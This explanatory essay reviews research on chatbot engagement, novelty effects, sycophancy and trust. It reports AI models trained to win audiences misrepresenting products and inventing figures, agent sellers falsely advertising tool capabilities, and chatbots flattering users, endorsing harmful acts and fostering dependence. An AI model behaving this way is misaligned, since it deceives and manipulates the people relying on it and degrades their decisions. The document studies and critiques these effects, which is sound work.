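Chai tested a simple way to vary replies, which Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Blending Is All You Need*. They combined three small chatbots, two with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one with 13 billion. Each time the user sent a message, the app picked one of the three at random to reply. The chance of any particular reply is therefore the average of the chances that the three models give it:

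P(reply | conversation) = ⅓ · [P₁(reply | conversation) + P₂(reply | conversation) + P₃(reply | conversation)]

Each model receives the whole conversation, including the other two models' replies, so a joke from one can influence another's next reply. Only one model runs per message, which keeps the blend's computing needs low.

In an A/B test, Chai assigned each group of new users either one of the three models, the blend, or OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5, and followed the groups for 30 days. A user counts as engaged at time t if they interact with the app within a set window around t, and a group's engagement E(t) is the share of its users who are engaged. E(t) reflects both how much people use the app and how many of them stay, because the formula divides by everyone in the group, including people who have left. Lu and colleagues nevertheless describe it as time spent per visiting user.

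They assumed that engagement follows a power curve, E(t) = α · t^γ, so the comparison between a test group and a control group is a straight line on logarithmic axes:

log(E_test / E_control) = Δα + Δγ · log t

Δα is the advantage at the start, and a positive Δγ means the advantage grows over time. The control was Pygmalion, one of the two smaller models.

| Chatbot | Advantage at the start (Δα) | Growth of the advantage (Δγ) | Computation per reply |
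|---|---|---|---|
| Pygmalion 6B (control) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Chai 6B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.1 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 29.2 |
| Blend of the three small models | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

On day 20, the blend was ahead of GPT-3.5 and each of its own components on both engagement and retention, but the size of its lead is unclear. Taken literally, the fitted numbers would make the blend thousands of times as engaging as Pygmalion, so they must be in some other unit, and only the ranking is usable. The paper also gives the size of each group as at least 10,000 users in one place and 5,000 in another, and its table has no margins of error.

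Variety may explain the gain, but the study can't show that it does. The blend beat its best component, so the average quality of the three models can't fully explain the result. Lu and colleagues credit the models' different strengths and the more diverse replies that come from combining them, but they didn't measure diversity. Another possibility is that small models tend to copy their own earlier replies until a different model breaks the pattern. Users would then be responding to less repetition, which isn't quite the same as wanting something new. Chai could have tested this by picking one model at random for each whole conversation. Users would still have talked to all three models over the month, but no model would have continued another's replies.

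The comparison with GPT-3.5 is also uneven. Chai had tuned the small models on conversations and used its engagement reward model to pick their best replies, and the paper mentions neither step for GPT-3.5. No one checked the replies for accuracy, or for whether a character contradicted itself when the model behind it changed.

### Liking a change because it is new

Users sometimes respond to a change mainly because it is new, and the response fades as they get used to it. This novelty effect can make a short A/B test overstate the lasting benefit. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues at Microsoft, 2021) contrasts it with the primacy effect, in which use grows as people adopt a feature. MiniMax's long-standing users need time to get used to a changed character, which is closer to the primacy effect.

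In a hypothetical example, users of a chatbot send 100 messages a week. A more playful version raises this to 108 in the first week, but the figure falls to 103.5, 101.3 and 100.1 over the next three weeks and eventually settles at 99. A one-week test would show a gain of 8% and a four-week test an average gain of 3.2%, although the lasting effect is a loss of 1%.

In a test on the msn.com homepage, Microsoft replaced the Outlook.com button with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28% and clicks on the whole page by 4.7%, but the button's gain shrank quickly from day to day. Sadeghi and colleagues believe that people kept clicking because they expected Outlook.com, and also tried the neighbouring button, which got 27% more clicks. Microsoft stopped the test early to avoid annoying users. In another test, a bug that showed people a blank page sharply increased page views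 because they kept reloading it. Early engagement can therefore come from confusion as well as enjoyment.

Plotting the effect day by day is the obvious check, but it can mislead because the people who have used a new feature on the most days are also the keenest users, who may react differently from everyone else. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) adds that some tests launched at a weekend show a trend that looks very much like a novelty effect. A more reliable design holds back a third group and switches it to the new version later. In the example above, people who first got the playful version in week four would send 108 messages that week, while those who had used it from the start would send 100.1. Both groups use the same version in the same week, so the gap of about eight messages measures how much of the novelty has worn off.

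The advantage of Chai's blend doesn't look like a typical novelty effect, because it grew over the month. The week-long tests behind Meta's social chat characters are more vulnerable to novelty effects. A livelier character might well raise use by several per cent for a week but make no difference after three months.

### What competing for an audience does to accuracy

People tend to notice a claim that is more striking than its rivals, whether or not it is true. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested how training a model to win an audience affects its accuracy. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For every task, they instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

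For each source, the model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 audience members, each with a short biography, and chose the version more likely to win each member's purchase, vote or like. Some of the biographies are of film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The simpler of two training methods taught the model to imitate the version most of the audience preferred. The other method, text feedback, also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

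El and Zou then compared the trained and untrained models on 1,024 new sources per task, and GPT-4o checked the messages for problems. The results for text feedback were:

| Task | Model | Win rate against the untrained model | Problem measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
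| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Numbers not in the source | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Numbers not in the source | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Numbers not in the source | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Numbers not in the source | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist language in the campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts also became more common in both models.

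The abstract makes these results sound more dramatic than they are. It reports a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts, or from about 17 posts to 49. It omits that Llama's rate fell. It also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The sales figure is a win rate of 56.3% from the simpler method, which increased misrepresentation by only 5.7%, while the 14% rise comes from text feedback. The election figures similarly pair one model's gain in votes with the other's rise in disinformation.

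The check for disinformation only looked for numbers in a message that weren't in the source. One trained model changed a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80, which counts, but a false claim without a number would have passed. The check was also somewhat noisy. Its three runs on the untrained Llama's sales pitches found misrepresentation in 1.8% to 2.5% of them, so the rise to 2.6% may not be real. Qwen's rise on social media is much larger than that variation.

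When El and Zou repeated the training with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, the trained models still won more often. On average, misrepresentation rose again by 18% and populist language by 19%. Unsafe encouragement fell slightly, and made-up numbers in campaign statements didn't change on average, so the loss of accuracy evidently depends on who is judging.

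People preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions too, in 56.2% of 925 choices. The significance test treats all 925 as independent, although they came from 38 people judging 49 pairs of descriptions. By the design-effect formula given earlier for Meta's test, the result would no longer be significant if about 15% of the variation lay between pairs, which is quite possible when some pairs have an obvious winner. The participants also could not easily check whether a description was accurate. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication, which might reduce the problem.

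There appears to be no direct replication. A useful one would include a model trained on randomly chosen messages, to separate the effect of the audience's preferences from the effect of further training itself.

The closest later test gave models instructions instead of training them. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built simulated markets from real software tools that fetch data from Amazon or Instagram. AI agents acting as sellers wrote the tools' descriptions, and other agents chose a tool from the descriptions alone. The sellers' only objective was to get their tool selected more often. With all five models tested, the sellers came to advertise data that their tools usually failed to return.

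The damage depended heavily on the model. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the seller on Amazon, false claims of this kind rose from 0.4 to 5.6 per description, and buyers' success fell from 89% to about 30%, roughly what random choice would give. With the other four models, buyers' success never fell by more than seven percentage points, and it rose in 11 of 16 markets because fuller descriptions helped buyers choose. Competing for attention can therefore make information more useful if sellers stay mostly honest. Gemini's sellers exaggerated only mildly when one added sentence asked them to claim only what their tools return. El and Zou's models had a similar instruction throughout and still got worse, perhaps because training had rewarded them for ignoring it.

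Training on real votes from a social network gave more mixed results. In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) trained a reward model on 400,000 Reddit comments to predict which would score well with readers, then used it to train six language models. When the training conversations were ordinary chats, all six models did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. When the conversations came from Reddit, three did worse and three did better, so the abstract's claim that factuality fell "consistently" across all conditions is wrong.

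The reward may not be the only cause of these declines, because Scott and Roberts didn't train any models on an unrelated reward for comparison. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) found that truthfulness also falls when models learn to imitate posts from Reddit or Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The models trained on ordinary chats never imitated Reddit posts directly, but a reward based on Reddit votes may have pushed them towards the same style.

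The models probably kept their factual knowledge, since scores on a broad knowledge test fell by no more than one percentage point in the ordinary-chat version. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found something similar after training for immediate user satisfaction. The association between what a model had observed and what it claimed fell from 0.58 to 0.27, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), while its underlying beliefs changed much less. This fits the weakness of Meta's heart-based reward model, which scored tone well but factual accuracy poorly.

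### Feeds of generated media

The share of AI content does not indicate quality in feeds made up of AI-generated video, such as Meta's Vibes and OpenAI's former Sora feed. Better measures would be how much the videos differ from one another and whether viewers later feel their time was well spent. Neither company appears to have published such figures.

Most available figures for larger platforms concern volume. Kapwing's 59% figure for new TikTok accounts, which Constantin reported, is one of the few that describe what people see. According to *TikTok kaže trikrat več UI-brozge kot YouTube* in the Slovenian magazine Monitor, Kapwing examined a new profile's feed and about 10,000 TikTok videos in 20 categories. Junk was most common in children's videos, followed by science and education, health and history. Viewers in those categories often have difficulty spotting errors.

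*先生成后治理 美媒：AI垃圾内容泛滥成灾 科技巨头也坐不住了* (2026), a New York Times report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, brings together figures that music and video services have published on uploads and removals. The music service Deezer said that nearly half of the tracks it receives each day are AI-generated, though their share of listening could be far smaller. Spotify said it had removed 75 million spam tracks in a year, a total that includes duplicates and bulk uploads as well as AI music. Google's researchers said YouTube had removed 130,000 low-quality channels in six months.

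Paul Shovlin, an AI specialist at Ohio University, says in the same report that many platforms gained engagement from this material, but that it became a burden as users struggled to find the good content they wanted. This would be a platform-wide novelty effect, but it is an expert's judgement that nobody has measured in an experiment. YouTube has some reason to distrust its own view counts, since it closed 16 channels that had 4.7 billion views between them, as Constantin (2026) reports in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*. It is also testing surveys that ask viewers to identify junk. These should catch videos that people watch but resent, although they may miss a polished health video that is wrong. Creators who don't show their faces complain that the crackdown penalises them too.

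None of these studies randomly gave people more or less varied output and then measured whether they trusted or relied on it, so direct evidence on novelty and trust is missing. Aidan Walker, who studies online trends at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the Times that users are increasingly dissatisfied with AI junk, but a person can dislike a feed without believing its videos any less. Variety could even help people calibrate their trust in some cases. Someone who regenerates an answer about a drug dose and gets a different number has good reason to trust the chatbot less, a warning they would not get if it repeated the same wrong number.

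## How agreeable answers change trust

Several teams have randomly assigned people to chatbots that agreed with them more or less and then measured trust, which nobody has yet done for novelty. Their results conflict. People trusted a chatbot more when it took their side in a quarrel, but less when it endorsed their guesses at quiz questions. In another experiment, the effect of agreement depended on whether the chatbot also praised them. Differences in what each team compared the agreeable chatbot with explain much of the conflict.

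### How often chatbots take the user's side

Earlier tests of sycophancy mostly checked whether a model accepts a false statement, such as that Nice is the capital of France. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions, views or self-image. A reply can do this while contradicting the user, for example by telling someone who thinks they did something wrong that they did what was right for them.

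The team put three kinds of prompt to 11 models: 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as faking a former supervisor's signature. For the advice requests and harmful acts, GPT-4o labelled the replies, and the team calculated

action endorsement rate = A / (A + R)

Here A is the number of replies that explicitly affirm the user's action, and R is the number that explicitly don't affirm it. For the Reddit posts, the models could give only a verdict.

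In a preprint of the study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say the human advice they used for comparison came from Reddit replies and professional columnists. The human advisers affirmed the user's action 39% of the time. The models did so about 87% of the time on average, which is 48 percentage points higher. The models also sided with 51% of the Reddit posters and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts.

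The abstract's much-quoted figure, that AI affirms users 49% more often than humans do, is probably a difference in percentage points. Stanford University (2026) attributes it to the advice requests and Reddit posts together, so it is probably the average of two gaps, 48 and 51 points. In relative terms, the models affirmed people who wanted advice more than twice as often as humans did.

The human endorsement rate for the Reddit posts is 0% only because Cheng and colleagues picked posts that the community had condemned. The endorsement rate also excludes replies without an explicit verdict, which were the majority. The median model gave explicit verdicts on 885 of the 3,027 advice requests, so a rate of 87% would mean that it openly endorsed the user in about a quarter of all its replies. The researchers found the same pattern when they counted the remaining replies in other ways. They tested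 the models between March and August 2025, and those models are now several generations old.

### Taking sides in a quarrel

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined being one of the Reddit posters and read a reply that either backed or faulted them. One also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the remaining experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The team instructed the chatbot to treat each person's actions as either "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or the opposite.

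The table shows how much agreement changed participants' ratings, in points on a seven-point scale (or from 0 to 7 for trust).

| Rating | Imagined conflict, style varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
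| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in its capability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, agreeable replies made people 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. They also raised both kinds of trust by 8–9% and the stated likelihood of returning by 13%. Participants then wrote messages to the other person in the conflict, and 75% of those who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read agreeable ones. This may be partly because the agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

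The team also varied who people thought had written the reply. People trusted a reply less if they thought an AI had written it, but it changed their view of the conflict just as much. Labelling advice as AI-generated may therefore make people trust it less without reducing its influence on them.

The main weakness of these experiments is that they had no ordinary chatbot for comparison. The team left out neutral replies because participants often read them as approval. The experiments therefore compared an agreeable chatbot with one that told people they had behaved badly, and some of the gap in trust may come from people distrusting the chatbot that criticised them. In the live chats, that criticism could also have been wrong, since no outsider had judged those conflicts. The 13% reflects what people said they intended to do after a single session, which is much weaker evidence than people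 opening the app the following week.

### Quiz questions and driverless cars

Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, found the opposite effect, with people relying less on a chatbot that agreed with them. One hundred people answered three factual questions, such as the month Napoleon died. Half used ordinary ChatGPT, and half used a version that Carro had instructed to agree with whatever they said. Everyone had to consult the chatbot on the first question but could skip it on the next two. With ordinary ChatGPT, 47 of the 50 participants used the chatbot and followed it throughout, compared with 29 of 50 with the sycophantic version.

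Even 29 probably overstates how many people trusted the sycophantic version. Carro counted participants as trusting the chatbot if they asked it the question and then gave the answer it supported. When a chatbot agrees with everything, anyone who asks it and then keeps their original guess meets this definition. That would explain why, of the 16 people who followed the sycophantic chatbot throughout without ever seeing the correct answers, 15 described its responses as unreliable or inaccurate.

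Carro showed half of each group the correct answer after every question, to find out whether people objected to the errors or to the agreement itself. Trust in the sycophantic chatbot, measured on a survey scale, fell significantly among people who saw the answers (p = 0.0016) but not among those who didn't (p = 0.26). With about 25 people in each subgroup, this doesn't establish that the two reacted differently, but it weakens Carro's conclusion that trust fell whether or not people could check the answers. However, 12 of the 16 loyal users named the chatbot's habit of agreeing as the problem, so some people distrusted it without seeing any answers.

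Carro also rejected 70 of 170 participants, some because the sycophantic chatbot had mistakenly given an accurate answer. The results therefore describe a chatbot that agreed every time and was no help with a question the user had got wrong, so people had good reason to stop using it.

In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) found that the effect of a chatbot's agreement on its perceived authenticity depended on its tone. In their experiment, 224 people discussed driverless cars with one of four versions of a chatbot, which either adopted the user's opinion or kept giving both pros and cons, and was either warm and full of praise or neutral in tone. When the chatbot praised users, adopting their opinion lowered its perceived authenticity from 4.03 to 3.55 out of 7. When its tone was neutral, adopting their opinion raised perceived authenticity from 3.71 to 4.09. One participant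 thought the neutral chatbot agreed with him because he was making good points. Another, who got praise as well as agreement, compared the chatbot to a "yes man".

The evidence on trust itself is less direct. Sun and Wang estimated how far these differences in authenticity carried over into trust, and the interval around their estimate for trust in the chatbot's competence only just excludes zero. Participants barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the complimentary versions 4.97 for friendliness and praise and the neutral ones 4.81. That gap is about the size of its standard error, which is hard to reconcile with the significant test result they report for it.

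However, the published results from Cheng and colleagues show a similar pattern. Their estimates imply that agreement raised trust in the chatbot's integrity by 0.61 points when the reply sounded machine-like but by only about 0.04 points when it sounded warm. Two teams using different tasks found signs that agreement raises trust more when the chatbot isn't obviously friendly. A company that removes gushing praise from its chatbot but leaves the agreement could make the sycophancy more convincing.

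### Why the results differ

Ordinary chatbots already agree with users a good deal, so an experiment's result depends on whether it compares a sycophantic chatbot with an ordinary one or a critical one. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) included both comparisons. It tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one with no special instructions, one told to put accuracy before agreement, and two told to be sycophantic to different degrees. When a simulated user kept pressing a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up with the right answer 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60% and the most sycophantic one 9%. All four did about equally well on a knowledge test without such pressure.

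Two hundred people then discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. They rated their trust in the accuracy-first version at 3.73 out of 5 and in the ordinary one at 4.26. Neither sycophantic version earned significantly more trust, respect or satisfaction than the ordinary one. The accuracy-first version also made people less confident in their opinion more often, in 13.9% of discussions compared with 3.6% for the ordinary version.

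| Study | Task | Agreeable chatbot compared with | Correct answers | Measures of trust | Effect of agreement on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Personal conflicts | A chatbot that faulted the user | None shown | Survey and intention to return | Higher |
| Carro | Quiz questions | Ordinary ChatGPT | Shown to half | Survey and continued use | Lower |
| Sun and Wang | Opinions on driverless cars | A chatbot that gave both sides | None available | Survey | Higher if neutral in tone, lower if full of praise |
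| Naveed and Fain | Opinions on policy | An ordinary and an accuracy-first chatbot | None available | Survey | Lower for the accuracy-first chatbot, no gain beyond the ordinary one |

These results fit a pattern in which trust rises as a chatbot goes from critical to moderately agreeable, then levels off and eventually falls. Cheng and colleagues compared critical and moderately agreeable chatbots, while Carro compared ordinary ChatGPT with a version far past the point where trust peaks. No single experiment has traced the whole curve, and the tasks differ enough that its shape may be different for quizzes and personal disputes.

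People also seem to lose trust mainly when they recognise sycophancy. The sycophancy of Carro's chatbot was so exaggerated that many participants treated the session as abnormal, and 38% said they would go on using language models under different conditions, such as with ordinary ChatGPT. Sycophancy is harder to recognise in a personal conflict, such as an argument about a wedding, because users can't look up who was right as they could look up the date of Napoleon's death. In the experiments on conflicts, participants often called the chatbot "objective" or "fair", about as often when it had agreed with them as when it hadn't.

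It is still unclear whether people dislike disagreement or the way a chatbot expresses it. Naveed and Fain instructed their accuracy-first version to be respectful, but the instructions changed its tone as well as how often it agreed. They also measured accuracy and trust on different tasks, so participants may never have seen the accuracy that failed to raise their trust.

### What people do with agreeable advice

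Surveys can miss changes in reliance. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students who were new to machine learning to fix two faulty programs, one with a sycophantic chatbot that endorsed their misconceptions and the other with a corrective chatbot. About 47% of interactions with the sycophantic chatbot were unhelpful over-reliance, compared with 3% for the corrective one, and the students did significantly worse with it. Yet they rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% noticed no difference between them.

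This is a small study, and it gave the corrective chatbot an unusual advantage. A separate model with access to the solutions identified the student's misconception and passed it to both chatbots. An ordinary chatbot would often miss the misconception. The students' inability to see the difference is still striking, because each of them used both versions and got some feedback from the programs' performance scores.

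*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a much larger and more reassuring experiment. It gave 1,510 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as choosing how much of $3 to send to a stranger or predicting what a company will earn. Most of the decisions had real money at stake. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made some decisions alone, some after about three minutes with a chatbot designed to resemble ChatGPT, and some after talking to a more sycophantic version instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

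The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. But it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, narrowing the gap between their choices by about a fifth. On tasks with a correct answer, it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. The more sycophantic version, in which 77% of considerations supported the user, left the gap about as wide as when people decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had expected even the ordinary chatbot to push people further apart.

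Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect a chatbot to take their side, so they discount its support but still learn from the facts and objections it mentions. Consistent with this, the ordinary chatbot narrowed the differences between people's choices more among those who use AI at least weekly than among less frequent users. But few people's self-image depends much on an earnings forecast, and someone who wants to hear that a break-up wasn't their fault may be less inclined to discount a supportive reply.

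### Accepting 90% of answers from a system that is right 70% of the time

A hypothetical example shows how many errors misplaced trust lets through. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions, 70 correctly and 30 incorrectly, and the user accepts 90 of the answers. If the user can't tell good answers from bad ones, they accept 90% of each:

- right answers accepted = 70 × 0.9 = 63
- wrong answers accepted = 30 × 0.9 = 27

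Of the answers the user accepts, 30% are wrong. This matches the chatbot's overall error rate, so the user's judgement has not made the accepted answers more accurate. By rejecting ten answers, a user could accept as few as 20 wrong ones, if all ten rejected answers were wrong, or as many as 30, if all ten were right.

Users can accept a chatbot's answers as often as it is right and still accept many wrong ones. If a chatbot gets 70 of 100 answers right and a user accepts 70 at random, the user will on average accept 21 wrong answers and reject 21 right ones. To do better, the user has to pick out the wrong answers and reject those. Sycophancy makes this harder because the chatbot's errors then match what the user already believes.

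Suppose a user would answer 60 of 100 questions correctly alone. A sycophantic chatbot confirms those 60 answers, endorses 30 of the user's 40 mistakes and corrects the other ten, so it is right 70% of the time. If the user accepts every agreement and rejects every correction, they accept 90 of the chatbot's answers, 30 of which are wrong. Although the chatbot has told them they were correct 90 times, they finish with 60 right answers, the same number as without it.

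The same user would have done better with a chatbot whose errors fell at random. They would have accepted 63 right answers and correctly answered about six of the ten questions where they rejected the chatbot's answer, for a total of 69. Both chatbots have the same accuracy and the user accepts 90% of answers from each, so an auditor who recorded only those two figures would miss the harm.

Agreement can also make people too certain without flattery. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows mathematically that even a perfectly rational user is likely to become more confident in a false idea if a chatbot supplies only examples that fit it. For instance, someone who wrongly thinks a hidden rule allows only even numbers will become more certain with every even number the chatbot offers, although each one also fits the real rule.

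Current models vary widely in how readily they follow a user. Shapira and colleagues suggested answers that contradicted the model's own, half of them correct and half incorrect. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. But Opus 5 also adopted only 27% of suggestions from sources described as trustworthy, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. A model that rarely adopts users' suggestions may therefore also reject good evidence, which would give users different errors to catch.

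### Users who notice

Some users notice sycophancy. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, covering the second half of 2025, and analysed how people described the problem. The simplest sign was praise at the start of a reply. Other users ran small tests. One user building a start-up proposed weak business ideas to see whether ChatGPT would object, but it supported them. Others gave another chatbot the same prompt, or rephrased a question to see whether the answer changed to suit them.

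Many users then tried to work around the problem. Some wrote standing instructions that told ChatGPT to challenge them, or asked questions that gave no hint of the answer they wanted. One recommended asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas, instead of saying that bananas had made them ill and asking about allergies. Others skipped the compliments, switched to a competitor or stopped discussing personal matters with chatbots. Skipping the compliments is probably the least effective of these, because the rest of the answer can still be slanted towards the user.

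Discovering the flattery could be painful. One user, encouraged by ChatGPT, had been sure that a project would succeed, then lost all motivation after realising that the praise meant little. Their trust in the chatbot may have become better calibrated, but they also lost confidence in their own judgement.

Other people valued the affirmation, particularly those dealing with trauma, poor mental health or isolation. Some said it had helped them recognise abuse or get through a crisis, and one who worked in mental health praised GPT-4o for acknowledging how hard it is to seek help. Noshin and colleagues therefore argue against removing sycophancy entirely and suggest adapting it to the situation. However, much of what these users valued was warmth, which a chatbot can offer without endorsing a false belief or a bad plan. For example, it isn't sycophantic to tell someone they were brave to ask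 for help if that is true.

The forum can't show how common either view is. Noshin and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the discussion expressed positive feelings about sycophancy and 9% negative ones, but they counted words from lists, a method that easily misclassifies sarcasm. People who never noticed the flattery also had no reason to post about it.

### From agreement to trust to further use

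Cheng and colleagues propose that these effects form a loop. Users rate agreeable replies highly, trust the chatbot more and come back to it. Companies train their models on users' approval, which makes the models even more agreeable. The companies have little reason to stop, because agreement increases use. Repeated use may also replace conversations with friends who would have objected.

The link from agreement to trust has the best support, but the experiments suggest that beyond some point, more agreement stops increasing trust. People trusted an agreeable chatbot more than a critical one, but making an ordinary chatbot more agreeable did not detectably increase trust. A loop that depended on ever-increasing agreement would eventually stop producing more reward, though perhaps only after the model had become quite sycophantic.

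The evidence that trust leads to further use is weaker. The experiments on conflicts measured only whether people intended to use the chatbot again, and people in Naveed and Fain's study exchanged about as many messages with each version of the chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann came closer to measuring real demand by asking participants after each chat whether a later chat should use the same chatbot or a different one, and telling them that some people's choices would be carried out. Participants chose to keep the more sycophantic version 1.5 percentage points less often than the ordinary one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable.

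Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, found that when people seeking personal advice could choose between response styles, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better. Users also reportedly returned more often with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, although it differed from its predecessor in ways other than sycophancy.

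Researchers have mostly used simulated users, as Williams and colleagues did, to test whether training a model on user approval makes it more agreeable. Nobody appears to have repeatedly retrained a chatbot on real people's ratings and then checked whether those people used it more and made worse decisions.

Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 models from 17 companies and found no upward trend in sycophancy since 2024. We would expect such a trend if the loop were running freely across the industry. All 102 models gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The messages concerned choices such as savings and forecasts, so flattery about people's relationships or talents may still have risen. Companies have also been training against sycophancy, which could hide a continuing pressure towards it. Cheng and colleagues doubt that the market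 will reduce sycophancy, and want regulators to require tests for it before a model's release. The steady level across these models is consistent with that doubt.

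## Trust and attachment over weeks of use

Most of the experiments on agreeable chatbots lasted a single session, which is enough to measure a first impression. But people use chatbots for months. In that time they may tire of the chatbot's charm or discover that some of its answers were wrong, and some may come to depend on the conversations.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trials of this so far, with 3,534 British adults. The researchers, from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, varied how strongly a chatbot's replies encouraged a personal relationship, then tracked how much participants liked the chatbot and wanted to keep talking to it.

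### A dial for friendliness

The easiest way to make a chatbot friendly is to tell it to be, but users can undo this by asking it to be more formal. Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector instead. Inside a language model, each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another such list, which researchers add to the activations to push the model's replies in a chosen direction:

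h′ = h + λv

Here h is the activations at one layer, v is the steering vector and λ sets its strength. A positive λ makes the model friendlier, a negative λ makes it colder and zero leaves it unchanged.

To find v, the team had language models write pairs of replies to the same message, one that tried to build a relationship and one that avoided it. The relationship-seeking replies might joke, express emotion, claim experiences a chatbot can't have had or take a personal interest in the user. Training then adjusted v, but not the model itself, to minimise

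loss = −log σ(dβ · [Δ(warm) − Δ(cold)])

Δ is the change in a reply's log-probability when the researchers add d · v to the activations, where d is randomly 1 or −1. β is a constant, and σ is the same function as in the reward-model formula. When d is 1, the loss falls if adding the vector favours the warm reply over the cold one, and when d is −1, it falls if subtracting the vector favours the cold reply.

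The team applied the vector to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. In a calibration study with 297 people, perceived relationship-seeking rose steadily with λ while the replies stayed coherent. The vector's effect was also hard to override. When simulated users asked for a different style, the steered model's score moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, compared with about four points for models that had only received instructions.

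The dial also changed how sycophantic the model was. Its average sycophancy score rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, though the trials used a slightly narrower range of λ. People with a friendlier chatbot therefore probably had a more sycophantic one too, and the trials can't separate the two effects.

In the main trial, 1,996 people chatted for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of five values of λ from −1 to 1, to emotional topics or debates about UK policy, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier chats. Another 1,506 people had one session and answered follow-up questions about a month later.

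### Liking and wanting

Research on addiction distinguishes liking, the pleasure of an experience, from wanting, the drive to have it again. They usually go together, but a gambler can still want to play after it has stopped being fun. Kirk and colleagues measured liking after every chat by asking how likeable and engaging the chatbot was. Their main measure of wanting was a weekly question about whether people felt sad that the week's conversations were over.

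The table compares results for the friendly versions (λ above zero) with those for the cold ones (λ below zero), either averaged over the trial or measured at its end.

| Rating, from 0 to 100 | Friendly minus cold |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's chats end | +6.0 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 |
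| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the chatbot as more friend than tool | +14.5 |

In the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to four points. About half of this change came from people finding the friendly versions less engaging over time, and half from people finding the cold ones more engaging. A company that relied on first-session ratings would have overestimated the friendly versions' later advantage nearly threefold.

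Wanting, by contrast, increased. Sadness at the end of the week rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions, and faster with the friendlier ones. The fitted trend implies that the gap in sadness between friendly and cold versions widened by about three points over the month. Friendly versions also made people more likely to say they intended to seek AI companionship, but this effect was absent a month after a single session.

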